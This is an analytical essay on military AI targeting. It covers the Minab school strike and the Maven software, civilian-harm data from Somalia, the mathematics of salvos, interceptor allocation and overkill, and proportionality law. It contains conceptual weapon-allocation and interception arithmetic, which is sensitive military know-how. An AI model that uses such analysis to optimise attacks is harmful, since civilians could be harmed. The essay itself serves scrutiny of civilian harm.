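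Published accounts broadly agree that the original mistake was American intelligence still treating the school's site as military. The land had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but the school later got its own walls and entrance and operated openly. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news outlet Semafor.

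The accounts differ over why nobody caught the outdated record:

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Former officers and people familiar with the campaign, in Semafor | Human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school |
| Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry, in Bloomberg | Old intelligence and images, too little time, cuts in civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI |
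| Palantir | No evidence that the software was at fault; the company is not responsible for the underlying data |

Albergotti's sources say that the compound had probably been on a US Central Command target list that American analysts have built up over decades. People review such targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images, but a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to ask. Much of this is inferred from how the system normally works to what "would have" happened at Minab.

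Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, but they were involved in the inquiry and so were closer to the evidence. They said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had cut the time for finalising targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence and so relied on it too heavily.

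The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a third version, in which Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The same article quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was "human error in wartime" and probably not new technology. An AI-generated list sounds different from a list built up over decades. Software may have assembled the day's targets from old entries, which would make both descriptions true, but none of these accounts establishes that.

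Palantir has an obvious interest in its denial, but the denial fits the officials' account quite well. If Maven was not designed to find stale records, it would have flagged neither stale records nor current ones, so staff could not infer from the absence of a flag that a record was current. Treating the absence of a flag as clearance would be an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors, because every participant who had a chance to revise an answer had received advice. The cadets' low rate of commission errors therefore gives little reassurance about errors of omission.

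Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a program could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet. He may be right that such checks were technically possible. If comparison software had flagged even 200 of the 1,000 targets, reviewers could have concentrated on those. But somebody has to decide to run the check on every target, including those nobody doubts. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir built new tools after the strike to re-examine the underlying intelligence in this way.

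The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings on the Iran school strike by early December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that an inquiry opened in March had interviewed service members involved but released no results. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another town. Its report is not binding and does not settle how much the software contributed.

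### How often people misidentify targets

Part of the case for autonomous weapons is that people perform badly without them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could show more restraint than a soldier, because it does not have to shoot first to save itself and feels no fear or anger. Heller, whom Bo was replying to, makes a similar argument about accuracy.

CNA describes an error that fits Arkin's argument. In May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Afghanistan had come under attack every day for a week. They saw four figures moving on a nearby ridge who appeared to be men digging a fighting position, one with what looked like a weapon. The soldiers attacked in self-defence, killing one girl and wounding four others, aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. A machine with no life to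 lose could have waited for a better look, but it would still have had to tell a sickle from a rifle.

Fear explains less about two other mistakes, in which the people watching the targeted vehicles were not in danger from them at that moment and had plenty of time. In February 2010, a US drone crew watched a group of vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present, but the soldiers on the ground who had to decide never heard this. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. In Kabul in August 2021, days after a suicide bombing at the airport, American forces followed a white car for about eight hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber and fired a missile. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake nearly three weeks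 later.

People also mistake their own side for the enemy. By CNA's count, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, or 17 percent. At least ten of the dead were Marines in Nasiriyah. American aircraft attacked them after the pilots heard that no friendly forces were north of a bridge.

A machine's error rate cannot be compared with that 17 percent, or with the estimate that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. Both figures are shares of casualties, not of all the people and vehicles that soldiers judged. CNA recommends that governments collect comparable rates of mistaken attacks for autonomous and other weapons. It adds that if autonomous weapons prove better, using them might count as a "feasible precaution," which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires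 attackers to take. The argument is sound, but as Bo pointed out, the statistics on human error needed to support it are missing.

The human error rate also depends on how an army plans. After an attack in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, the international force in Afghanistan changed its planning. It placed snipers in advance so that troops needed fewer bombs, and spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties from its operations fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA credits this to making decisions earlier and leaving fewer to be made under pressure. But a decision made well in advance can go out of date, as Minab shows.

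Software may do more good by aiding such procedures than by replacing the person firing. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), another CNA report, examined how civilians came to harm in thousands of incidents. In one, a pilot attached information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly troops. A program that compared the two locations might have caught the error. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help militaries improve their record. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* objects that developers have optimized targeting systems to select and nominate targets, not to reduce civilian harm. Both positions can be right, because software could reduce civilian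 harm even if armed forces have mostly bought it for other purposes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept, an investigative news site, and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or improved accuracy. The Airwars version, by Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates its arrival at an airbase there to December 2017, relying on Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the numbers, from which the last row follows:

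| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes. If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from deadlier ones. The evidence that strikes became more harmful is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large between the two shares would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

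The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Each change alone could produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike.

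The timing suggests that the rules mattered. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, counts 19 American strikes in Somalia in 2016, when the Obama administration had already widened the permitted grounds for attack. If the two counts are comparable, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven fell in the remaining twelve months, nearly all of them in 2017. The pace would then have more than doubled before the software arrived. It rose again afterwards, to about 76 strikes a year, but nobody can separate the effect of the looser rules on that rise from the effect of Maven.

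Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept. It used Airwars data too, so it is not independent support.

The records have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the collection method may have changed during the "after" period. The same page gave a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions in the whole campaign since 2007, but the new analysis has at least 104 in four years. The analysis therefore probably includes strikes with a weaker link to American forces, or uses revised records.

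The official figures are no better. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. But internal command documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) listed allegations that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

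The biggest gap is that outsiders don't know which strikes used Maven, because American officials have rarely said. Airwars describes a statement about strikes in Iraq in 2024 as the first in which the US military publicly credited the software with finding the targets of particular strikes. A proper test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Intercept admits that the available data can't establish what AI contributed, so its headline suggests more than its evidence supports. The claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia more accurate is no better supported.

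### More strikes, more errors

Better software can lower the error rate and still leave more people dead by mistake, because

expected mistaken strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are mistaken

Suppose an air force strikes 2,000 targets found by slow methods, and 3 percent of them are wrong, so it makes 60 mistaken strikes. With faster software it strikes 13,000 targets, and only 1 percent are wrong, but it makes 130 mistaken strikes. Mistakes fall only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows. In this example, the error rate would have to fall below about 0.46 percent. The error rates and the 2,000 are invented, but 13,000 is about the number of targets Central Command said it had struck in Iran by 9 April 2026, according to Vision of Humanity.

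In Somalia the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. To keep the number of strikes that harmed civilians at about nine, their share of all strikes would have had to fall from 14 percent to 6 percent.

The error rate is fixed in the formula, but adding targets may raise it. An air force that has struck its clearest targets has to move on to more doubtful ones, as Israeli officers said happened with Lavender. Reviewers also have less time for each target. If 50 reviewers have ten hours each before an attack, they can spend five hours on each of 100 targets but only half an hour on each of 1,000. Cutting the number of reviewers also reduces the time available for each target.

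Software also creates decisions that people would not otherwise face. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his friends were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people then mistook for a threat, and a less sensitive program would have spared the men by missing it.

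The total number of errors falls if planners use more accurate software only to get through a fixed list of targets faster. An army could also use the time it saves to check each target more carefully, though in the opening assault on Iran there was pressure to do the opposite.

The effect should be weaker for a battery that waits for approaching aircraft, because the traffic and the enemy determine how many objects it must identify. For such a battery, better identification should reduce mistaken shots, unless automation makes batteries so cheap to operate that armed forces deploy many more of them.

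## Overkill: more fire than a target needs

Premise 2 is that the response to a misjudged object will often exceed what any threat required. Testing this partly means finding out whether defenders fire more than they would have needed to stop the supposed attacker.

"Overkill" has three meanings. During the Cold War it described nuclear arsenals larger than either side needed to destroy the other, a meaning that doesn't apply to a single engagement. It can also mean firing surplus shots at one target, as when a battery fires four missiles and the first would have been enough. The third meaning is using a weapon that is too powerful or expensive for the target, as when a battery fires one Patriot missile at a cheap drone.

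### What a second missile adds

Let p be the chance that one missile destroys the target. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, all n of them miss with a probability of (1 − p)^n, so

chance of a kill = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.7, this gives:

| Missiles fired | Chance of a kill | Added by the last missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 percent | 70 points |
| 2 | 91 percent | 21 points |
| 3 | 97.3 percent | 6.3 points |
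| 4 | 99.2 percent | 1.9 points |

In a two-shot salvo, the first missile would destroy the target alone 70 percent of the time, but the crew can't know beforehand when the second will be unnecessary.

The formula overstates the chance of success when missiles share a weakness. Suppose that jamming, a wrong prediction of the target's path, or some other problem defeats every missile at once 10 percent of the time. If one missile still succeeds 70 percent of the time overall, two succeed about 86 percent of the time instead of 91, and adding more missiles can't raise the chance above 90 percent.

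A battery with enough time can save missiles by using shoot-look-shoot. The second missile is then necessary only 30 percent of the time, so the average is 1.3 missiles per target. Mistakes in damage assessment change the result:

| Method | Missiles per target | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two-shot salvo | 2 | 91 percent |
| Fire, look, fire again if needed | 1.3 | 91 percent |
| Same, but 20 percent of kills look like survivors | 1.44 | 91 percent |
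| Same, but 20 percent of survivors look like kills | 1.24 | 87 percent |

The difficulty in the third row is real, because a ballistic missile breaks up when an interceptor hits it, and a large falling piece may look like an intact missile on radar. A cautious crew tends to fire again when in doubt, because wasting an interceptor is usually better than letting an incoming missile through.

Checking whether the first interceptor has hit also takes time. A ballistic missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers 20 kilometres in ten seconds, which may be too short a time to check before launching a second interceptor. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes 80 seconds to cover the same distance. That would leave time to check, but a battery that has classed the airliner as a missile may use a method of fire that skips this step.

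### The same salvo fired at an airliner

If p, the chance that one missile destroys its target, is also 0.7 for a misidentified airliner, the airliner has a 30 percent chance of surviving one missile and a 9 percent chance of surviving two. The second missile lowers the airliner's chance of survival by 21 percentage points, as much as it lowers a real attacker's, so firing it to guard against a missed threat also makes a false alarm deadlier.

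In the earlier example of a thousand tracks, the software raised alarms for 9.5 attackers and 19.8 harmless aircraft on average. If the battery fires at all of them, a second missile at each target stops about two more attackers and destroys about four more harmless aircraft. Apart from the cost of the missile, the firing threshold is the same for both shots, because the second raises the chance of stopping an attacker and the chance of destroying a harmless aircraft in the same proportion.

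Firing one missile and then looking helps the airliner only if someone uses the pause to recheck the target's identity, which the US Army's definition of damage assessment does not require. Without a recheck, if the first missile misses, the crew sees that the target is still flying and fires again, so the airliner's chance of survival is still 9 percent. If a recheck caught the mistake half the time, that chance would rise to 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 19.5 percent.

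### Twenty munitions and ten targets

Surplus shots can also result from poor coordination. Suppose 20 munitions each choose at random among ten targets, and every munition destroys what it attacks. Each target has a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of escaping all 20. On average, the munitions strike 8.8 different targets and leave about one untouched, and about 11 munitions are surplus.

Ten of those munitions would have been surplus even with perfect coordination, because there are only ten targets. The effect of poor coordination is clearer with ten munitions, which could strike every target if each were assigned a different one, but would strike only 6.5 on average without that coordination.

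When munitions sometimes fail, each target may need more than one. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, compares random choice with spreading the shots as evenly as possible. With m interceptors and n threats, random choice leaves an average of

missed threats = n × (1 − p/n)^m

If 20 interceptors face ten threats and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping its target, an average of 2.3 threats get through when the interceptors choose targets at random, and 0.9 when they are spread evenly. A defence that chooses at random would need about 33 interceptors to do as well as 20 spread evenly. Hong proves that an even spread is always best when identical interceptors are fired at identical threats in a single salvo. Each extra interceptor aimed at the same threat adds less protection than the one before, so if one threat faces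 three interceptors and another faces one, moving an interceptor from the first to the second improves the defence.

### How algorithms divide the fire

Real threats differ in how much damage they can do, so spreading weapons evenly among them is often wrong. Mathematicians have studied the general question, called the weapon-target assignment problem, since the 1950s. A standard method gives each target a value, then repeatedly assigns the next weapon to the target where it reduces expected damage the most.

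Suppose a battery's software assigns a value of 10 to stopping a cruise missile and 2 to stopping a drone, again with p = 0.7. The first interceptor fired at the cruise missile removes 7 units of expected damage, and a second removes 2.1. The first fired at the drone removes 1.4, while a third at the cruise missile would remove only 0.63. With three interceptors, the software sends two at the cruise missile and one at the drone. If each interceptor also costs 1 unit, the software fires no more than these three. The second shot at the cruise missile is deliberate, even though it will usually be surplus.

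*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for a group of drones or batteries without a central commander. Each member lists the assignments that would most reduce the expected damage and sends its list to the others. Every member then merges the lists, accepts the best assignment and deletes any others that involve the same weapon or target, because the benefit of a shot depends on what else is aimed at the same target. The members repeat the process until they find no further improvement or run out of time. In simulations of small problems, one or two rounds of messages produced results almost as good as the best possible assignment.

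The method requires each drone to wait for lists from all the others, although the design assumes that drones don't know how many others there are. If jamming cuts off one drone, the rest could wait indefinitely. If they proceed without it, it may attack a target that they have already assigned to another drone. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) reports simulations in which ordinary pursuit methods succeeded only 45 to 50 percent of the time under moderate message loss. The paper's own design, which let interceptors continue from stored plans and predictions, succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with up to 60 percent of messages lost. These figures measure successful interceptions, so they don't show how many shots were surplus.

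Mammadov and colleagues suggest that better weapon assignment can help prevent unintended escalation, but their simulations include no harmless objects. If the software mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile, it gives the airliner a value of 10 and assigns two interceptors to it.

Naval analysts use a related model, devised by the American officer Wayne Hughes, for fleets that exchange missiles:

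ships put out of action = (missiles on course to hit − missiles the defenders stop) / hits needed per ship

In one model of missile combat, if four ships can each stop four missiles and withstand one hit but not two, a salvo of 16 does no damage and a salvo of 24 disables all four. The extra six missiles in a salvo of 30 are overkill if the attacker has judged the defence correctly, but they protect it if it has underestimated the defence. If each ship can stop five missiles, 24 disable only two ships, while 30 still disable all four. In later versions of the model, each missile succeeds or fails by chance, which gives a cautious attacker another reason to fire extra.

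### Duplicate tracks and decoys

Even perfect assignment software wastes missiles if its list of targets is wrong. If one aircraft appears as two tracks, the battery may assign two missiles to each track and send all four at the same aircraft. A misidentified airliner would have a 0.8 percent chance of surviving four missiles, compared with 9 percent for the intended two.

Decoys have a similar effect. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors and faces ten real missiles and ten decoys that it cannot tell apart. It can send only one interceptor at each object. With p = 0.7, an average of three real missiles get through, compared with 0.9 without decoys, and the battery spends ten interceptors on decoys. UNIAN's *ПВО нового поколения*, a Russian-language report from a Ukrainian news agency, cites an assessment by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute that Russia now launches hundreds of drones, missiles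 and decoys at once.

Recognizing the type of drone may not solve the problem. Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* identifies the debris as probably from Gerbera drones. A Gerbera can be an empty decoy or carry explosives, so software could identify the model correctly and still fail to determine whether a particular drone was dangerous.

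An early report by Espreso gives the number of drones over Poland as 17, most of them decoys, while wPolityce.pl's *Rosyjskie drony nad Polską. Prokuratura chowa akta w szafie* (2026) gives more than 30. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down at least three. According to RBC-Ukraine, the German newspaper Bild reported that the fighters used Sidewinder missiles costing over €400,000 each against drones worth a few thousand euros.

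One missile hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, but nobody was hurt. TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa* reports that in September 2026 Polish prosecutors concluded that a Sidewinder from an F-35 had hit the roof and that its warhead had exploded. Early reports had blamed a Polish F-16. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) adds that the F-35's pilot was Dutch and that fighters had fired three air-to-air missiles in the area. The prosecutors did not disclose whether the missile missed or malfunctioned.

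There were three drones near Wyryki, so the firing of three missiles is not a sign that one target was shot at more often than needed. The case better fits the other meaning of overkill, because the missile was expensive for a small drone and its warhead could damage several buildings. Poland's operational commander had explicitly ordered the shot, so the case is not evidence that a machine chose the wrong target. General Roman Polko told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles are not meant for shooting down drones, but he also said that a drone left alone could have reached an arms factory or a block of flats.

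### Interceptors used in Ukraine and against Iran

Ukraine has reduced the mismatch between weapon and target by using cheap interceptor drones. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, according to UNIAN, compared with $20,000 to $50,000 for the Shahed attack drones that Russia and Iran use. Three interceptors sent at one Shahed would still cost less than the Shahed. Patriot missiles remain scarce in Ukraine, and UNN's *While Ukraine lacks sufficient air defense missiles* relays a report that crews may fire only one at each ballistic missile.

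The United States and its partners fired far more interceptors in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, estimates that their Patriot batteries fired 943 missiles in the first 96 hours (UNIAN). Small Wars Journal (2026) estimates that the United States used 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 newest Patriot interceptors. At $3.9 million each, those cost between $4.1 billion and $5.6 billion. CSIS analysts, working from public information (Army Times, 2026), estimated that about a third of the American stock of Patriots remained by late July (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

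Many reports compared a $4 million Patriot interceptor with a $20,000 drone. Hindustan Times' *Iran's missile math* says that Patriots had been largely successful against both drones and ballistic missiles, citing the United Arab Emirates' claim that they stopped more than 90 percent. Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) explains that this interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys its target by colliding with it. Using one against a drone is therefore excessive more because of its price and scarcity than because of its explosive power.

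How often this happened is unclear. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, CSIS researcher Park does not separate interceptors fired at drones from those fired at ballistic missiles. He sees no good alternative to interceptors against ballistic missiles. Fighters also shot down drones with guided rockets costing $20,000 to $30,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*.

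The most detailed figures on surplus shots come from an Iranian attack on an air base in Jordan on 9 September 2026. Unnamed officials quoted in Mint's *The US is burning through its supply of interceptors* said American forces fired 60 to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors at about 20 ballistic missiles. THAAD intercepts missiles higher and earlier than Patriot does. UNN puts the total at about 82 interceptors, or four per missile, and reports that 18 of the 20 missiles were stopped.

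Many of those shots may have been needed, though most look surplus at first. If the defenders had fired four at each missile, and each shot had an independent 70 percent chance of success, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance of two or more missiles getting through. A success rate of 44 percent per shot would fit the result better, and at that rate two shots per missile would have stopped only about 69 percent of the missiles. The interceptors may also have shared a weakness, or the batteries may have divided their fire unevenly. Some of the Patriots may have been second attempts at missiles that THAAD had missed. The total alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

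### When surplus fire makes sense

Once a crew has correctly identified an attacker, another shot is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds the value of the missile. For the nth missile in a salvo, the condition is

p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) × damage from a missed threat > value of the missile

Suppose a ballistic missile would cause $1 billion in damage, and each interceptor costs $4 million and has a 70% chance of destroying its target. The fifth interceptor prevents an expected $5.7 million in damage and the sixth only $1.7 million, so firing five is rational. If a drone would cause $20 million in damage, firing two interceptors makes sense even if the drone cost only $20,000. If it would cause $5 million, even one interceptor costs more than it is expected to save. Comparing the prices of the interceptor and the drone leaves out the damage, which matters more to this decision.

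A missile's price is also a poor measure of its value when the defender may run out. Firing only one interceptor at the billion-dollar threat makes sense if saving the second is worth more than $210 million. The risk of running out may explain Ukraine's restraint. It also explains why cheap drones can be useful to Iran even when defenders shoot them down. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that Iran was trying to exhaust the defenders' interceptors, according to Hindustan Times. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by July Iran was mixing attack drones with ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short.

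Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn (2011), in *The Fighter Problem*, study an aircraft with a limited supply of missiles that meets enemies at random times. They prove that an aircraft with more missiles should save more for later. However, if any surviving enemy is certain to shoot the aircraft down, an aircraft with more missiles should sometimes fire fewer at the present enemy. A salvo that looks too large or too small may therefore be correct given the defender's stock and the time remaining.

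### Telling a deliberate salvo from a machine error

Launch records could show why a battery fired extra missiles. If the second missile launched before the first could have reached the target, and the operation plan prescribed two shots, the battery carried out a planned salvo. If the second launched after the radar had recorded a kill, the fault probably lies in damage assessment or in the software that uses that assessment. Four missiles assigned to two tracks, with wreckage from only one aircraft, would suggest that the system had tracked one aircraft as two.

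Patterns across many engagements would also help distinguish deliberate salvos from machine error. Planners who choose salvos deliberately should fire more at dangerous targets and fewer as stocks run down. Surplus fire caused by machine error should increase when data links fail or tracks multiply. Ukraine's practice of firing only one Patriot when missiles are short is consistent with deliberate choice. The Jordan attack is harder to interpret, because the United States fired about four interceptors per target when its stocks were already low. The value of the base could justify that, but poor coordination could also explain it. Testing whether automation makes salvos larger would require replaying the same raid to batteries in manual and automatic mode.

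The known cases of misidentified aircraft provide little evidence of surplus fire. The two missiles fired at each airliner were no more than a normal salvo against a real attacker. Gettysburg fired only one missile at each jet, as the Kuwaiti pilot reportedly did. The most useful comparison would be the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003, apparently in automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of missiles fired.

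## When force is disproportionate

Counting surplus missiles does not settle whether a battery used disproportionate force, because the laws of war set no limit on how many missiles a defender may fire at one target. People call force disproportionate in four different senses, three of which are legal rules:

| Standard | What it judges | What it compares that with | Main text or case |
|---|---|---|---|
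| Targeting proportionality | Civilian harm expected from one attack | Military advantage anticipated | Additional Protocol I (1977) |
| Self-defence proportionality | A state's whole defensive action | Force needed to end or repel the attack | *Nicaragua* (1986), *Oil Platforms* (2003) |
| Limits on countermeasures and reprisals | A normally unlawful act meant to make another state obey the law | Injury from that state's earlier breach | *Naulilaa* (1928), Articles on State Responsibility (2001) |
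| Matching reply | Retaliation | Injury suffered | None; the ordinary idea of "an eye for an eye" |

### What each standard allows

Targeting proportionality applies to every attack, whichever side started the war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Enemy soldiers' deaths and wasted ammunition do not count as harm under this rule. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

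In self-defence, proportionality concerns the size of a state's whole response. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and in *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that the response must be both necessary and proportional. The court applied this test in *Oil Platforms*. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy responded by destroying Iranian oil platforms during a larger operation against Iranian forces. The court held that this response was not proportionate, given that an unidentified party had laid the mine and that it had sunk no ship and killed nobody.

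An operation against warships on the open sea might satisfy targeting proportionality because it harms no civilians, but still be far larger than self-defence allows. Conversely, a country under real attack can stay within the limits of self-defence but violate targeting proportionality if it bombs a launcher with one missile left, expecting to destroy the crowded hospital beside it. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* raises the related question of whether killings that satisfy targeting proportionality can still be unlawful in a war of aggression.

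*Naulilaa*, the leading case on reprisals, arose from a misunderstanding in Angola in 1914. An interpreter's errors turned a visit into a confrontation in which Portuguese troops killed three Germans, and German colonial forces then attacked several Portuguese posts. The arbitrators ruled in 1928 that Portugal had committed no prior breach of international law, that Germany had not asked for redress, and that the attacks were out of all proportion to the incident. The UN Charter has since prohibited armed reprisals in peacetime. Countermeasures must be peaceful and, under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, "commensurate with the injury suffered". During a war, a narrow right to reprisals remains, but states bound by Additional Protocol I may not direct them at civilians.

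A reply can match an injury exactly and still be illegal. If a state loses an airliner with 170 people aboard and shoots down one of the offender's airliners with 170 aboard, it breaks all three legal rules. Freezing the offender's bank accounts does not resemble the injury but may be a lawful countermeasure. A country repelling an invasion may also lawfully kill many more soldiers than it has lost. The American rules of engagement of 2005 allow defenders to exceed the intensity of an attack as long as they use no more force than they need to defeat it.

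### Lawful overkill and unlawful single shots

A battery that fires surplus interceptors at a ballistic missile over an empty sea does not violate targeting proportionality, because there are no civilians to harm. Over a city, the expected harm from falling debris would have to be weighed against the damage the missile would have done.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats each engagement of a target as one attack, however many shots it involves. On this view, a commander has to weigh the expected harm of a salvo as a whole.

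Surplus fire at people is different because the laws of war protect soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering. A swarm of weapons that could not recognize such soldiers might keep striking them until none survived. The ICRC thinks this could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means refusing to spare anyone.

A single bomb is disproportionate if it destroys an apartment block full of people to kill one low-ranking fighter, even if no smaller weapon was available. The dispute over the casualty allowances reported for Lavender's targets is about strikes of this kind. Firing records alone are poor evidence of disproportionate force in the legal sense, because an investigator also needs to know what harm the attacker expected and what they hoped to gain.

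### What misidentification does to each standard

If the coastal battery mistakes the passenger plane for a bomber and shoots it down, it gains no military advantage and kills everyone aboard, including 170 passengers. The harm is plainly excessive in hindsight, but courts judge an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time. The attack would therefore satisfy targeting proportionality if the battery's crew reasonably believed it was firing at a lone bomber over the sea, because it would have expected a large military advantage and no civilian harm.

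Targeting proportionality gives little protection against false alarms, because the number of civilians a crew expects to harm depends on what it thinks the target is. Most of the protection has to come from the duty to identify the target properly.

A claim of self-defence fails more clearly, because a harmless plane is not an armed attack and no force was necessary to stop it. Countermeasures also require an actual earlier breach. According to the commentary on the 2001 Articles, a state that takes them on a wrong assessment does so at its own risk. There is no settled test for a matching reply in the ordinary sense. The victims' government may measure its reply by the deaths or by what it thinks the other side intended.

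In peacetime the rules are stricter still. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, states agreed to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026) argues that any such use is on its face a breach, even if the aircraft has entered airspace without permission or is suspected of involvement in terrorism. The ban does not affect a state's rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. Police and other security forces must also follow human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people would probably be incompatible with that requirement.

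### The duty to verify and the doubt rule

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts. For the coastal battery, they would be:

- gathering information, such as radar data, IFF replies and flight schedules
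- assessing its reliability, for instance by checking that the radar is aligned
- deciding whether the kind of object, here an enemy bomber, is a lawful target
- confirming that the particular track about to be attacked is such a bomber

The Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 failed at the reliability check if its misaligned radar was the cause. Verification also has to continue until the attack. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals under which a place on an approved target list is not enough without current intelligence. An outdated record like the one for the school at Minab would not meet that requirement. (The UN-backed mission's finding there was of indiscriminate attacks, a category that also includes disproportionate ones.)

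The duty is to do everything feasible, so an attacker who has done that does not breach it by being wrong. What is feasible depends on the time available and the danger of waiting, so a crew facing a missile 60 seconds away need not do as much as planners who have three weeks.

When verification is inconclusive, the protocol's doubt rule presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used by civilians is not being used for military purposes. The presumption about objects clearly covers an airliner suspected of carrying troops. It is less clear how it applies to a track that could be an airliner or a bomber, because the doubt is then about whether the object is normally used by civilians.

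States also disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari finds that Britain's manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. An ICRC commentary sets the strictest standard, requiring attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject that as unrealistic in war.

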